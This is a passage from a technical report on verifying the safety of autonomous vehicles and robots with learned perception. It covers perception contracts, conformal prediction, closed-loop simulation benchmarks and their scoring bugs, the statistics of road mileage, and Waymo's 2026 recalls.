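Another approach is to let every pixel vary by a small amount. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) explains why this doesn't help much. Turning a camera slightly can change every pixel in the image, so limits wide enough to include that change would be too loose to prove anything.

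Their own method works because they know g. They use simulated systems in which a simple program draws each picture from the state, such as Acrobot, an arm with two links. They divide the picture into its moving parts. The upper link rotates about a fixed point, while the lower link rotates and also moves with the end of the upper one. If the upper link's angle is between 45 and 50 degrees, the software can calculate the highest and lowest value that each pixel could have. It uses those limits to calculate limits on the policy network's action, and then on the next state.

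This produced valid reachable sets several steps ahead, with colour images of up to 100 by 100 pixels. The sets became looser with every step and tended to be looser for larger images. Bounding the images alone took 26 seconds for Acrobot at the largest size. A program cannot draw a real street exactly from a short list of angles. Estornell and colleagues say the method suits simulation, and that real scenes would need a further guarantee linking the simulation to reality.

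Most researchers therefore leave g out and describe perception only by how far the estimate ŝ can be from the true state s.

### Perception contracts

A perception contract is a rule, M, that lists the estimates perception may output for each true state. Miao and colleagues define it by two conditions. In this report's notation, with R as a set of safe states that the machine should never leave, they are:

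- Correctness: for every state s in R and every estimate ŝ in M(s), the next state f(s, π(ŝ)) is also in R.
- Conformance: for every state s in R and every environmental condition e under consideration, the actual estimate h(g(s, e)) is in M(s).

If both conditions hold and the machine starts in R, it stays there. Correctness involves no images, so software can prove it.

In the lane example, R contains every position within 90 cm of the centre. For the next position to be in R too, ŝ must be between 2s − 1.8 and 2s + 1.8 metres.

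| True position | Estimates the car can tolerate |
|---|---|
| 90 cm left of centre | From 3.6 m left to the exact centre |
| Centre | From 1.8 m left to 1.8 m right |
| 90 cm right of centre | From the exact centre to 3.6 m right |

At the right-hand edge, the estimate can be 2.7 metres too far right without sending the car out of its lane. If it is more than 90 cm too far left, the car crosses the line. The same size of error is harmless in one direction and dangerous in the other. (A realistic contract would be tighter, because this example ignores the car's heading and allows violent swerves.)

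Conformance is harder to establish because nobody can check every image a camera might produce. Researchers instead compare estimates with known positions on a sample of images. Miao and colleagues write that, for earlier contracts, researchers proved correctness by analysing the program but only tested conformance on data.

*Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) applies the idea to a vision-guided aircraft landing on a runway and a drone flying through a series of gates. Their states take 6 and 12 numbers to describe, compared with three for the straight lane keeping in earlier work. The paper's algorithm uses both the data and the safety requirement to refine the contract. It identifies a set of states and environmental conditions in which the aircraft can land safely, and conditions that might make landing unsafe, such as a low sun.

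That helps define an operational design domain. For example, an operator could forbid camera-guided landings when the sun is low. But the conditions marked as safe depend on the sample of images. If the sample has no wet runway, the analysis provides no evidence about landing on one.

### Deriving the requirement before choosing a network

*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) models the controller and the vehicle as a finite set of states and transitions between them. It leaves out the perception model and assumes that perception could output anything. An algorithm then finds the sequences of outputs that could lead to an unsafe state. The requirement on perception, called the weakest assumption, excludes those sequences and allows all others. Engineers can therefore derive this requirement before training a network.

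The paper's case study is TaxiNet, an experimental 24-layer network that helps an aircraft follow the centre line of a taxiway. From each camera image, TaxiNet estimates the aircraft's distance from the line and the angle between its heading and the line. The controller then steers the aircraft straight, left or right. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the line, and its heading must stay within 35 degrees of the line's direction.

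The requirement improves on a simple limit on each estimate because it can cover sequences. If a taxiway has a left, a middle and a right band, a wrong right turn takes the aircraft from the middle band to the right one, and a second takes it onto the grass unless a correct left turn in between brings it back. The weakest assumption would permit any number of wrong right turns as long as a correct left turn followed each one. The pedestrian detector in the earlier ten-frame example needed a requirement of this kind.

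Perception still needs testing under this method, because someone has to show that the real network never produces a forbidden sequence. The lack of a model for g makes this difficult too. The proof is for a simplified aircraft whose position jumps from band to band, so the simplification has to allow for everything the real aircraft could do.

### Replacing perception with its measured errors

Researchers can measure how often perception makes each kind of mistake and put those frequencies into a model of the loop, instead of proving that perception meets a limit. This model of perception is called a statistical abstraction. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) builds one for TaxiNet from 11,108 images, sorted by the aircraft's true position and the network's estimate. At each step, the model draws an estimate using the frequencies measured for the band of the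 taxiway the aircraft is in. Software called a probabilistic model checker can then calculate the chance that the modelled aircraft leaves the taxiway.

TaxiNet put the aircraft in the correct band for 62% of the images. Judging by the pattern of its mistakes, it did worst in one of the two outermost bands, where it was right for only 25% of 398 images and placed the aircraft in the middle band for 38%. An aircraft near the edge would therefore often go straight when it needed to turn back toward the middle.

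Using a table of frequencies means assuming that each estimate is independent of the others, which is risky for video, where mistakes tend to come in runs. The chance of five "middle" readings in a row from that outer band is about 0.8% if the estimates are independent, but 38% if the first mistake always leads to the next four.

The frequencies are also uncertain. Finding 101 correct readings in 398 images is compatible with a true rate from about 21% to 30%. Peper and colleagues therefore give each frequency a range, and the model checker uses the worst combination of values within those ranges. This gives a nested guarantee, such as "with 95% confidence in the data, at least 90% of runs are safe".

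Their results show that this caution can make the proved success rate much lower than the rate seen in simulation. In one test, a simulated robot had to reach a waypoint without hitting a barrier, using noisy estimates of the waypoint's position. The model checker could prove only that at least 58% of runs would succeed, although the robot succeeded in all 1,000 simulated runs in each of four test sets. The proved rate also depends heavily on how finely the model divides the space. When the researchers shrank the tiles from 0.8 to 0.75 units across, it rose from 7% to 70%, with no change to the robot.

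They report a much higher figure, 99.91%, for the toy car in the valley. But in both starting states they list, the car is already on the final slope and moving towards the goal at or near top speed. Under the benchmark's standard physics, it reaches the goal within about five steps even if it pushes the wrong way at every step. The figure is therefore weak evidence that the method can prove anything useful about perception.

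### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a way to turn a sample of past errors into a limit on the next one. A developer collects N perception errors, sorts them from smallest to largest, and uses the one in position

⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉

as the limit, where α is the acceptable chance of exceeding it and the brackets mean "round up". With 99 errors and α = 0.05, the limit is the 95th smallest.

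If the new error comes from the same source as the other 99, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has at most a 5% chance of landing in the top five. This holds for any network and any pattern of errors, as long as the errors are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely.

A guarantee on each estimate is much weaker over a whole run, because a robot makes many estimates. If the estimate at each of 100 steps independently has a 95% chance of staying within its limit, the chance that all of them do is 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6%.

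Real errors aren't independent. If they always rose and fell together, the chance of a failure somewhere in the run could be as low as 5%. (Clustering raised the risk in the ten-frame example, but here one large error is enough to break the guarantee.)

A developer who doesn't know how the errors are linked can add up the steps' failure probabilities, which gives a safe upper bound on the total in every case. To keep the total at 5% over 100 steps, each step can have a failure probability of only 0.05%, so its limit has to hold with 99.95% probability. The position in the formula can't be higher than N, the number of calibration runs, so N must be at least 1,999. With exactly 1,999 runs, the limit for each step is the largest error observed at that step, so one strange image can set it.

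Calibrating on whole runs avoids most of this problem. The developer records only the largest error in each run and applies the formula to those numbers. This requires only one 95% guarantee, for which 19 runs are enough in principle. With 1,999 runs, the limit is the 1,900th smallest value, so a few freak results no longer determine it. However, one bad moment, such as a sharp corner, raises the limit for the entire run.

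Geng and colleagues reduce that loss by calibrating separately for different states, because perception errors often depend on where the machine is or how fast it is moving. For example, a camera image may blur at high speed, and laser beams may reflect poorly at certain angles. The method divides the possible states into regions, records each run's largest error in each region, and splits the 5% among the regions. Errors at the corner then raise the limit only there.

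| Calibration for 95% over 100 steps | Chance of failure allowed per limit | Minimum number of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Every step separately | 0.05% | 1,999 |
| Seven regions, equal shares | 0.71% | 139 |
| Whole run, one limit | 5% | 19 |

The minimum for the regions assumes that every run passes through all seven.

### A toy car and a small racing car

Geng and colleagues feed these limits into reachability analysis. They tested the combination on the car in the valley and on a one-tenth-scale racing car that has to turn a corner between walls using a laser scanner.

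| | Valley car | Racing car |
|---|---|---|
| Input to perception | Image of 400 × 600 pixels | 21 laser distances |
| Length of a run | 90 steps | 50 steps (5 seconds) |
| Runs used to choose the regions | 500 | 1,000 |
| Runs used to set the limits | 1,500 | 1,000 |
| Separate test runs | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Number of regions | 7 | 9 |
| Test runs that stayed within the limits | 95.2% | 97.5% |
| Proved result, with 95% probability | Position known to within a range of 0.115 or less, on a track 1.8 long | At least 21 cm from the walls |
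| Verification time | 256 hours | 212.5 hours |

Setting a separate limit for each step would not have worked for the valley car, because 90 steps require at least 1,799 calibration runs. With 1,500, the formula gives no finite limit.

The researchers compared their method with a stronger alternative, which calibrates on whole runs but weights moments differently. For the valley car, dividing by state made the reachable sets 21% smaller in total than the best version of the alternative, but verification took about five times as long. With only two or three regions, their method did worse. For the racing car, the gain was slight, and the proved distance from the walls rose from 20 cm to 21 cm.

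Much of the computing time for the racing car is needed because its controller always steers fully left or fully right. When some possible states in a set lead to steering left and others to steering right, the software has to follow both branches, and the number of branches multiplies. Merging branches until no more than 25 remained cut the time to 49 hours, but it also reduced the proved distance from the walls to 9 cm.

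These are real guarantees about systems with learned perception, which is an achievement, but they cover conditions far simpler than a city street. It took nearly nine days of computing to verify five seconds of driving around one corner, with no other vehicles. The proof covers 95% of runs. In the other 5%, the car may still miss the wall, but this hasn't been proved. Lowering that share to one run in a million would take at least 999,999 calibration runs, because conformal prediction can't set a limit for events too rare for the size of its sample.

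### When the world differs from the calibration data

All of these guarantees are about a model, and they apply to the real machine only if the model's assumptions hold there. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025) surveyed 104 papers on control, verification and run-time assurance and extracted 423 assumptions. Safety was the most common kind of guarantee, but only 8.5% of the labels given to assumptions concerned sensing or perception, compared with 54% for modelling. Some papers may have included perception in a broader model without mentioning it separately, but their readers could then easily miss what the cameras have to do for the proof to apply.

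Conformal prediction depends on there being no distribution shift between calibration and use. Suppose the limit holds in 95% of calibration runs, all in clear weather. If a fifth of the runs in service are in fog, where the limit holds only half the time, it holds in 86% of runs overall, and failures are nearly three times as common as in calibration. The calculation itself does not detect this.

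In their valley-car experiment, Geng and colleagues trained the perception network without blurred images, then calibrated and tested it on blurred ones. They describe this as a test under distribution shift. It shows that a guarantee can still hold when conditions change after training, provided the developer calibrates again in the new conditions. It doesn't test what happens when conditions change after calibration.

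Calibration data also have to be recorded while the system itself is driving. Geng and colleagues collected every run with the controller they later verified, because a different controller would take the car to different places and produce different errors. Recordings of a human driver wouldn't meet this condition, and a new version of the planner would generally need new calibration runs.

Peper and colleagues try to detect a change of environment before the machine goes into service. They collect runs in the new environment and count how often perception gives each estimate in each tile of the state space. They apply Bayes' rule to the counts to work out which underlying frequencies are plausible, then draw many sets of these frequencies and check what share falls within the ranges used in the original proof. If 70% do, they have 70% confidence that the old description of perception still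 fits that tile.

They tested this on the robot with the waypoint, adding a constant bias to its estimates to create new environments. Four sets of runs without a bias received confidence values between 65% and 78%, and ten sets with a bias all received 0%. The test was easy, though, because even the smallest bias they included cut the robot's success rate from 100% to about 50%. They excluded smaller biases, for which a warning would be most valuable, because they couldn't say conclusively whether those environments still fitted the original proof.

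Another weakness is that the overall confidence value is the median across tiles, which can stay high while perception fails completely in a minority of them, such as those for the one stretch of road that faces the evening sun. Peper and colleagues chose the median because tiles with little data received very low values, which pulled down the more cautious measure, the minimum. Their formal guarantee, however, is for the minimum.

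Counting successes in the new environment would also have been simpler for this robot. A thousand runs without a failure give a 99% confidence interval that starts at 99.5%, far above the 58% from the proof. The proof method makes sense when complete runs are dangerous or expensive, since developers could in principle collect the frequencies from images taken at known positions. They could also reuse the frequencies after changing the controller, as long as perception makes the same errors in the same states.

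### Absolute or probabilistic proof

He, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*, argue that researchers should stop aiming for absolute proof in complex environments. An absolute proof has to show that the system is safe in every possible scenario. A probabilistic one has to show that

average of F(x) over P < θ

where x is a scenario, F(x) is 1 if the system fails in it and 0 if it doesn't, P is the distribution of scenarios in the real world, and θ is the highest acceptable failure rate.

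They argue mainly on practical grounds that the number of scenarios grows exponentially with the number of things that can vary, and that large networks make each scenario harder to analyse. Methods that handle this by over-approximating tend to label too many safe situations as unsafe, as with the waypoint robot's proved 58% and observed 100%. They also point out that aviation already uses a numerical target of one failure in a billion flight hours. For self-driving cars, they mention a crash rate of 5 in 10 million "per population", which half the respondents in a survey accepted. They don't give a time period for that figure, so nobody could test a car against it.

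An absolute proof of safety on a city street would have to assume something about cameras and other people that nobody can prove. To that extent He, Jia and colleagues are right, and any safety claim is probabilistic whether or not it states the probability. Worst-case proofs are still useful in such systems. Geng and colleagues use one for the controller and the physics, and use a probability only for perception. If the car leaves the proved set, an engineer knows that either the perception error exceeded its assumed limit or the model of the car was wrong. A failure rate for the whole system wouldn't narrow down the cause.

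He, Jia and colleagues prefer to rely more on direct statistics, partly because reachable sets and similar tools require explicit assumptions about the environment. Their own formula also contains such an assumption, in P. An average over P can be below θ even if nearly all the failures affect one group of people, such as wheelchair users, or occur in one kind of weather. If the sampled scenarios include too little of that weather, the calculated average will be too low, however rigorous the statistics.

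## How much can simulation and road mileage establish?

Developers who claim that a self-driving car fails in fewer than one trip in a million have to support the claim by counting failures over simulated or real trips. Simulation is cheap and can put a car in situations that would be too dangerous to stage, but the results depend on how well the simulator reproduces real driving conditions. Road testing avoids that problem, but deaths are so rare that measuring their rate takes hundreds of millions of miles, and developers change the software long before a test fleet has driven that far.

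Simulation is better at finding failures than at measuring how often they happen. Road mileage can support claims about the more common kinds of crash, but it is much weaker evidence about deaths, new software and unusual road conditions.

### What a simulator has to copy

A closed-loop simulator supplies the two functions that no driving model contains. The function g turns the state of the world into sensor readings, and f determines what happens next. For a car, f covers both the car's own motion and other people's reactions. An error in either function can make the car look safer or more dangerous than it is.

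If simulated camera images look unnatural, perception may miss a vehicle that it would detect on a real street, and engineers then look for a fault that doesn't exist. Images that are too clean are worse for safety, because a simulator without glare will let perception detect a pedestrian that it would miss in real images taken facing a low sun.

Errors in how a simulator models the car's motion can be just as misleading. Suppose a car travelling at 50 km/h starts braking 20 metres from a pedestrian. If the simulator assumes a dry road and braking at 7 m/s², the simulated car stops about 6 metres short of the pedestrian. On a wet road where the tyres manage only 4 m/s², the real car hits the pedestrian at about 21 km/h.

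Other road users are the hardest part to simulate. In non-reactive simulation, a car that brakes earlier than the human driver did may be hit from behind in a false crash, because the vehicle behind it is only replaying its recorded path. Simulated drivers who always give way create the opposite problem by making a planner that forces its way into gaps look safe.

A developer who offers simulation as evidence has to show, in some places by law, that the simulator is accurate enough for the purpose. For braking and steering, the developer can perform the same manoeuvre on a test track and compare the results. This method doesn't work for pedestrians' reactions to a near-collision, because nobody can repeatedly stage one with real people.

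### Hand-built worlds and rebuilt recordings

CARLA, the simulator behind Bench2Drive, uses streets, vehicles and weather that its developers modelled by hand, so a tester can place any object anywhere and render the view from any position. Traffic can react to the car throughout the test. But the images look artificial, and no team can model the full variety of a real city by hand. Developers also usually have to retrain their planner on CARLA images before testing it there.

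The alternative is to rebuild a scene from a real recording. *NeuroNCAP* (Ljungbergh, Tonderski et al., 2024) uses a neural radiance field (NeRF), a network that learns from a recorded drive what the scene looks like from nearby viewpoints. The software can also remove a recorded vehicle or send it along a new path. At each step, the NeRF draws the camera images from the car's current position, the planner outputs a path, a controller converts the path into steering and acceleration, and a simple vehicle model moves the car to its next position. The researchers could therefore test UniAD and VAD with their published weights, without retraining.

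The tests imitate those of Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates new cars for safety. Each test starts about four seconds before the car would crash if it kept its speed and steering. The other vehicle is stationary in the car's lane, coming towards the car in that lane, or crossing from the side. The researchers built the scenarios from 14 nuScenes recordings and ran each one 100 times with small random changes.

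They ran both planners with and without a correction step that moves the planned path away from predicted obstacles. UniAD normally includes this step and VAD doesn't. For comparison, they wrote a simple rule that holds the car's speed until the planners' own detections show an object less than two seconds ahead, then brakes.

| Share of runs that ended in a collision | Stationary vehicle | Oncoming vehicle | Crossing vehicle |
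|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD, network alone | 87.8% | 98.4% | 79.6% |
| UniAD with correction step | 34.8% | 92.4% | 78.8% |
| VAD, network alone | 96.2% | 99.6% | 81.6% |
| VAD with correction step | 28.7% | 73.6% | 49.8% |
| Simple rule, UniAD's detections | 9.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Simple rule, VAD's detections | 6.0% | 100% | 100% |

Both planners' paths had collision rates below 0.3% on the original recordings of the same 14 scenes. In the scenarios, unlike in the recordings, the car acts on its own plans and a crash is imminent. Since both conditions changed, the results can't show how much of the increase comes from closing the loop.

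These results do show that the planners failed to respond to the stationary vehicle. The simple rule usually avoided it using the same detections that the networks had, so perception had found it. Training perception and planning together evidently didn't guarantee that the planner would use the detections.

The correction step helped most with stationary vehicles, but it sometimes made things worse. It adjusts each point on the path separately, and in some runs it steered the car into the other vehicle and accelerated just before impact.

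The benchmark's score combines how often a car crashes with how hard. A run earns 5 points if the car avoids the collision. Otherwise it earns

4 × (1 − impact speed / impact speed if the car had done nothing)

with a minimum of 0. In the crossing scenarios, the simple rule with UniAD's detections crashed every time and scored 1.43. UniAD with its correction step crashed in 79% of runs and scored 1.33, because it hit the other vehicle harder. Neither the score nor the collision rate is enough by itself to choose between them.

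### Could the simulator have caused the crashes?

Ljungbergh and colleagues checked whether poor images could explain the results. UniAD's detection score was 0.490 on real images and 0.489 on NeRF versions of them, while VAD's fell from 0.449 to 0.413. In the crash scenarios, UniAD detected the other vehicle 83% to 98% of the time at 5 to 25 metres.

Those checks cover the decoded detections. UniAD's planner also uses the model's feature map directly, and a detection score doesn't measure whether artificial images have distorted that map. The images also get worse when the car moves far from the recorded path or comes very close to another vehicle, as happens in a near-crash.

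The vehicle model is easier to judge because its error has a known direction. It leaves out friction, so a simulated car may swerve more sharply than a real one could. The simulated car turns at a rate of v·tan(δ)/L, where v is the speed, δ the steering angle and L the distance between the axles, which gives a sideways acceleration of v²·tan(δ)/L. At 50 km/h, with 15 degrees of steering and 2.6 metres between the axles, that is about 20 m/s², roughly twice what ordinary tyres can provide on a dry road. This error can't explain why the planners crashed so often, but it would cast doubt on a planner that passed.

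Ljungbergh and colleagues describe passing their tests as necessary but not sufficient for good driving. The neural radiance field (NeRF) that renders the scenes can't accurately reproduce rain or bodies that change shape, so the tests include no pedestrians. The other vehicle also never reacts to the car being tested.

Newer simulators remove some of these limits. HUGSIM (2025) uses Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as many small, coloured, partly transparent blobs, and can draw views from well away from the recorded path. However, Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comfortably Stuck* that HUGSIM still scores the path the model planned instead of the path the car drove. The second version of NAVSIM never lets the model revise a plan as it drives, and the traffic at DriveE2E's rebuilt junctions only replays its recorded movements. None of these simulators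 combines realistic images, reactive traffic and a score for the driving itself.

### A benchmark that steered for the model

Even a fully closed-loop evaluation can give misleading results if the scoring or the surrounding software is wrong. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues found both problems in Bench2Drive, now the most used closed-loop benchmark for end-to-end planners.

Bench2Drive's comfort score mostly rewarded standing still. The benchmark divides each drive into one-second pieces and counts a piece as comfortable if the car's acceleration, jerk (how abruptly the acceleration changes) and turning stay within set limits. A stationary car always meets these limits, so every second it is stuck counts as comfortable.

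Moving cars nearly always failed because of coding errors. The code assumed 10 measurements a second, but the simulator records 20, which doubled the calculated jerk. The code also compared turning rates in degrees with limits in radians, which made the rates 57 times too large.

Across eight models, the comfort score correlated at 0.97 with time spent stationary. UniAD and VAD had the two highest comfort scores and the two lowest driving scores, and each was stationary for nearly half the time. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues corrected the code and scored comfort by distance instead of time, which cut the correlation to 0.06. SparseDriveV2 rose from last to fourth in the comfort ranking, and VAD fell from first to fifth.

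The other problem affected the driving score itself. Bench2Drive's default controller turns a model's planned path into a steering angle, but it also calculates the angle towards the next target point on the route. The controller uses the target-point angle instead whenever that angle is smaller than the model's, or when the car is far off course. In some scenarios, this replaced the model's steering in more than half of all frames.

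A closed-loop test is supposed to show whether a model can correct its own drift, but in this case the controller corrected it. The controller could also cancel a sharp swerve around an obstacle. The target points were wrong too. They were typically about 5 metres ahead of the car in the training data, but the median distance in UniAD's tests was 65 metres.

The researchers reran UniAD and VAD on ten routes with these faults removed. They also tested a car that had no sensor input and drove towards the target points at a constant 5 metres a second.

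| Driving score on ten routes | Default protocol | Model does its own steering | Target points also corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 53.4 | 19.8 | 26.1 |
| VAD | 52.4 | 52.5 | 59.3 |
| Constant speed, no sensors | 48.6 | not tested | not tested |

Under the default protocol, the car without sensors came within five points of both planners. A ten-route test is small and noisy, so VAD's 7-point gain may be chance. UniAD's 34-point fall is much harder to attribute to chance. UniAD completed three of the ten routes successfully under the default protocol and none when it had to steer itself.

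Of the eight models in the study, only UniAD and VAD used the default controller, so the fault doesn't discredit every Bench2Drive result. UniAD also ranked last of the eight planners in Wang and colleagues' comparison with NAVSIM, so a lower score wouldn't change its rank. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues noticed that UniAD's planner makes little use of its perception and prediction features. The NeuroNCAP tests had pointed to the same weakness in a different simulator, so it is less likely that either simulator caused it.

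### Finding failures and estimating their rate

Most simulated drives are uneventful. Suppose a crash requires five conditions at once: low sun, a wet road, a van parked near a crossing, a child behind the van and another car following closely. If each condition occurs independently in one run in ten, random sampling will produce all five together about once in 100,000 runs.

Adaptive search uses the result of each simulation run to choose the next one. The program might record the smallest gap between the car and any person. If the car misses a child by 30 centimetres, the program tries the same scene with the child stepping out slightly earlier, because a small change might turn the near miss into a collision. Occasionally it tries a very different scene, in case there are other dangers there.

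Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026), in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, use language models to write test scenarios. One model writes a scenario from the system's requirements and a description of where it will operate, a second model criticises it, and a simulator runs the revised version. The program then generates variations on the most revealing scenarios or requests new ones. It runs on a laptop, and they report that it found more edge cases than the methods they compared it with. They also cite evidence that even a crude simulator can expose faults in a robot's navigation software.

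A search like this can't give a failure rate. If it produces 200 crashes in 1,000 runs, the 20% reflects how well the search worked, because the program was designed to find crashes. If it produces none, the car may be safe, or the search may have missed the situations in which it crashes.

Importance sampling also concentrates on dangerous scenarios, but it keeps track of how much it has over-represented them. The estimated failure rate is

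(1/N) × Σ F(xᵢ) × P(xᵢ)/Q(xᵢ)

where N is the number of simulated scenarios and F(x) is 1 if the car fails in scenario x and 0 if it doesn't. P(x) is the scenario's probability on the road, and Q(x) is its probability in the simulated sample.

Suppose a planner fails only when another car cuts in very close ahead. Such cut-ins occur in 1 scenario in 100,000, and the planner fails in a tenth of them, so its true failure rate is 1 in a million. In 10,000 ordinary simulations, a tester would probably see no failures. If the tester instead makes half of the 10,000 runs close cut-ins, about 500 will fail. Each failure has a weight of 0.00001/0.5, or 0.00002, and the formula gives 500 × 0.00002/10,000, which is 1 in a million. Ordinary sampling would need more than 500 million runs to estimate the failure rate as precisely.

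A precise estimate can still be wrong if its inputs are wrong. If close cut-ins are ten times as common as the tester assumed, the true rate is ten times the estimate. The estimate is also ten times too low if the simulated brakes are better than the real ones, so that the planner fails in 1 cut-in in 100 in simulation but 1 in 10 on the road. The formula also omits failures in any situation that the tester didn't think to include in Q.

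Finding faults requires a less accurate simulator than estimating a failure rate does, because engineers can confirm a fault on a test track and then fix it. To estimate a rate, they need a simulator that correctly predicts how often the car fails in each situation, and real road data on how often each situation arises.

### The arithmetic of mileage

Suppose a fleet causes deaths at an average rate of λ per mile, and each death is independent of the others. The chance of driving n miles without a death is then e^(−λn). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance. Setting e^(−λn) equal to 0.05 gives λn = ln 20, or about 3, so the upper bound is

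λ ≤ 3/n

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, a US research organisation, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. The death rate for human drivers in the United States was 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher, a fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death, and further if any deaths occurred.

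| Deaths so far | Miles needed to show a rate of at most 1.09 per 100 million |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |
| 3 | 711 million |

Showing that the cars are better than human drivers takes even longer. If their true death rate were 20% lower, a fleet would need to drive roughly 5 billion miles to have a 50% chance of demonstrating any improvement at the same level of confidence.

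Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. A fleet of 4,500 cars, about the size of Waymo's today, would need 20 months if each car drove 100 miles a day.

The calculation assumes that the death rate stays constant for 20 months, but the software is unlikely to stay the same for that long. If the company releases a new version every three months, the fleet drives about 41 million miles on each one. With no deaths in those miles, the upper bound on the death rate is 7.3 per 100 million miles, nearly seven times the human rate.

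Restarting the mileage count after every update would be too strict, since most updates change only a small part of the system. But a company that carries old miles forward needs some reason other than the mileage to believe that the update hasn't introduced a new danger.

Waymo's school bus recall shows how averaging mileage across software releases can mislead. Some of its cars stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights, then set off again before the lights were off. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, ties this fault to software in use between a release on 20 August 2025 and another on 5 November. Miles driven before the August release would have provided no evidence about the fault, and including them in an average would have made it look rarer.

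The update may not have fixed the problem either. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, NHTSA opened an inquiry into the fix, covering 2,895 cars, on 6 November 2026. Most of the reported incidents happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo said the corrected software was fully in place.

### Waymo's crash record

Mileage is more informative about types of crash that are more common than fatal ones. Waymo claims that, on trips without a human driver, its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes that cause injury than human-driven vehicles (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

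Differences that large can be convincing even with few crashes. As an invented example, suppose human drivers would have had 40 serious crashes over the same miles and a self-driving fleet had 2. That is a 95% reduction, with a 95% confidence interval of about 82% to 99%, so chance is a poor explanation for the difference.

The choice of human drivers for the comparison is a bigger source of doubt. A fair comparison uses people who drive on the same kinds of road, at the same times and in the same weather, and allows for minor crashes that people never report. Waymo also has an obvious interest in the result.

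The Los Angeles Times' analysis of federal data, reported in *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026), found that Waymo's crashes per million miles were falling, although its crashes in Los Angeles tripled last year as the company added cars. The falling rate is encouraging, but it doesn't show how Waymo compares with human drivers.

A fleet-wide average is also weak evidence about any one type of driving. Waymo began freeway service in 2025 and offered it in only five of its 15 metropolitan areas, so its fleet could have a good overall record despite a serious weakness on freeways.

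### The recalls of 2026

Waymo filed three recalls in 2026 over cars that drove into places they should have avoided.

| Filed | Problem | Vehicles | Events described | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | Slowing but not stopping for flooded lanes on faster roads | 3,791 | 1, on 20 April | Limits on where and when the cars drive; permanent fix in development |
| June | Driving at speed into freeway work zones | 3,871 | 13, on three days in April and May | Software update, complete by 29 June |
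| November | Entering closed freeway lanes and continuing to drive | 4,488 | 11, from 1 October to 9 November | No driverless freeway trips; permanent fix in development |

The flooding case was a failure to act on a correct detection. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes how an empty car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going. The car would have passed a test that scored only detection. Waymo responded by narrowing the operational design domain, using weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads that might flood.

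The work-zone recall is less clear-cut. In April, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned work zones, five of them on the same day. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to improve the cars' response to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the behaviour to the software failing to recognise the work zone "and/or" wrongly giving priority to avoiding other freeway hazards.

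These causes call for different tests. A tester can use recorded images of work zones to check whether perception recognises the cones and signs. To find a wrong priority, the tester has to present the closed lane and another hazard together and see which one the car avoids. The filing gives no count for each cause, so an outsider can't tell which was more common.

The June update addressed both causes and made the cars slow down when they might be in a work zone. Waymo began returning to freeways on 25 June. Citing the November filing, Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that cars entered closed lanes eight times between 1 October and 6 November and three more times on 9 November.

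Two incidents in early November led California to ban driverless Waymo cars from its freeways. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a work zone on US Route 101 near Burlingame, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. The next day, a Waymo car in San Francisco tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles imposed the ban on 11 November, calling the cars an "imminent hazard". In the department's view, the incidents had happened despite an earlier restriction and the fixes made after May, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo then suspended driverless freeway trips in its other markets.

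### What the recalls are evidence of

The recalls are good evidence that a fix can look sufficient and still fail. Waymo returned to freeways after the April measures and again after the June update, so it evidently believed each had fixed the problem, but its cars entered closed lanes again both times.

Cars that run the same software can make the same mistake on the same day, which violates the mileage formula's assumption that events are independent. The 13 events in the June filing fell on three dates. If dangerous events come in groups of four on average, a clean record over n miles limits the rate of groups to 3/n per mile, and therefore the rate of events to about 12/n. The fleet would need four times as many miles to support the same limit on the event rate.

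The evidence about harm is thinner. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane entries in the November recall. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that a second recall, filed the same day, followed a collision that occurred after a car had acted on a police officer's directions and something then briefly blocked the officer from view. Even if the eleven closed-lane entries were independent, the absence of a collision is compatible with a collision risk as high as 24% per entry. Whether a car hits anyone in a closed lane depends heavily on whether workers are standing there.

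The filings also don't show how Waymo compares with human drivers in work zones. They don't include the number of closed lanes the cars passed correctly, and people drive into closed lanes too. Waymo's cars could have far fewer serious crashes overall and still be unusually dangerous to road workers, because crashes involving road workers are a small share of the total.

The filings don't describe Waymo's testing before each release, so they can't show whether recorded data, simulation or road tests should have caught these faults. Waymo is still testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. These tests can show how often a specialist has to take over at a closed lane, but not what the car would have done without the takeover.

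## Can a run-time monitor protect against errors in the learned parts?

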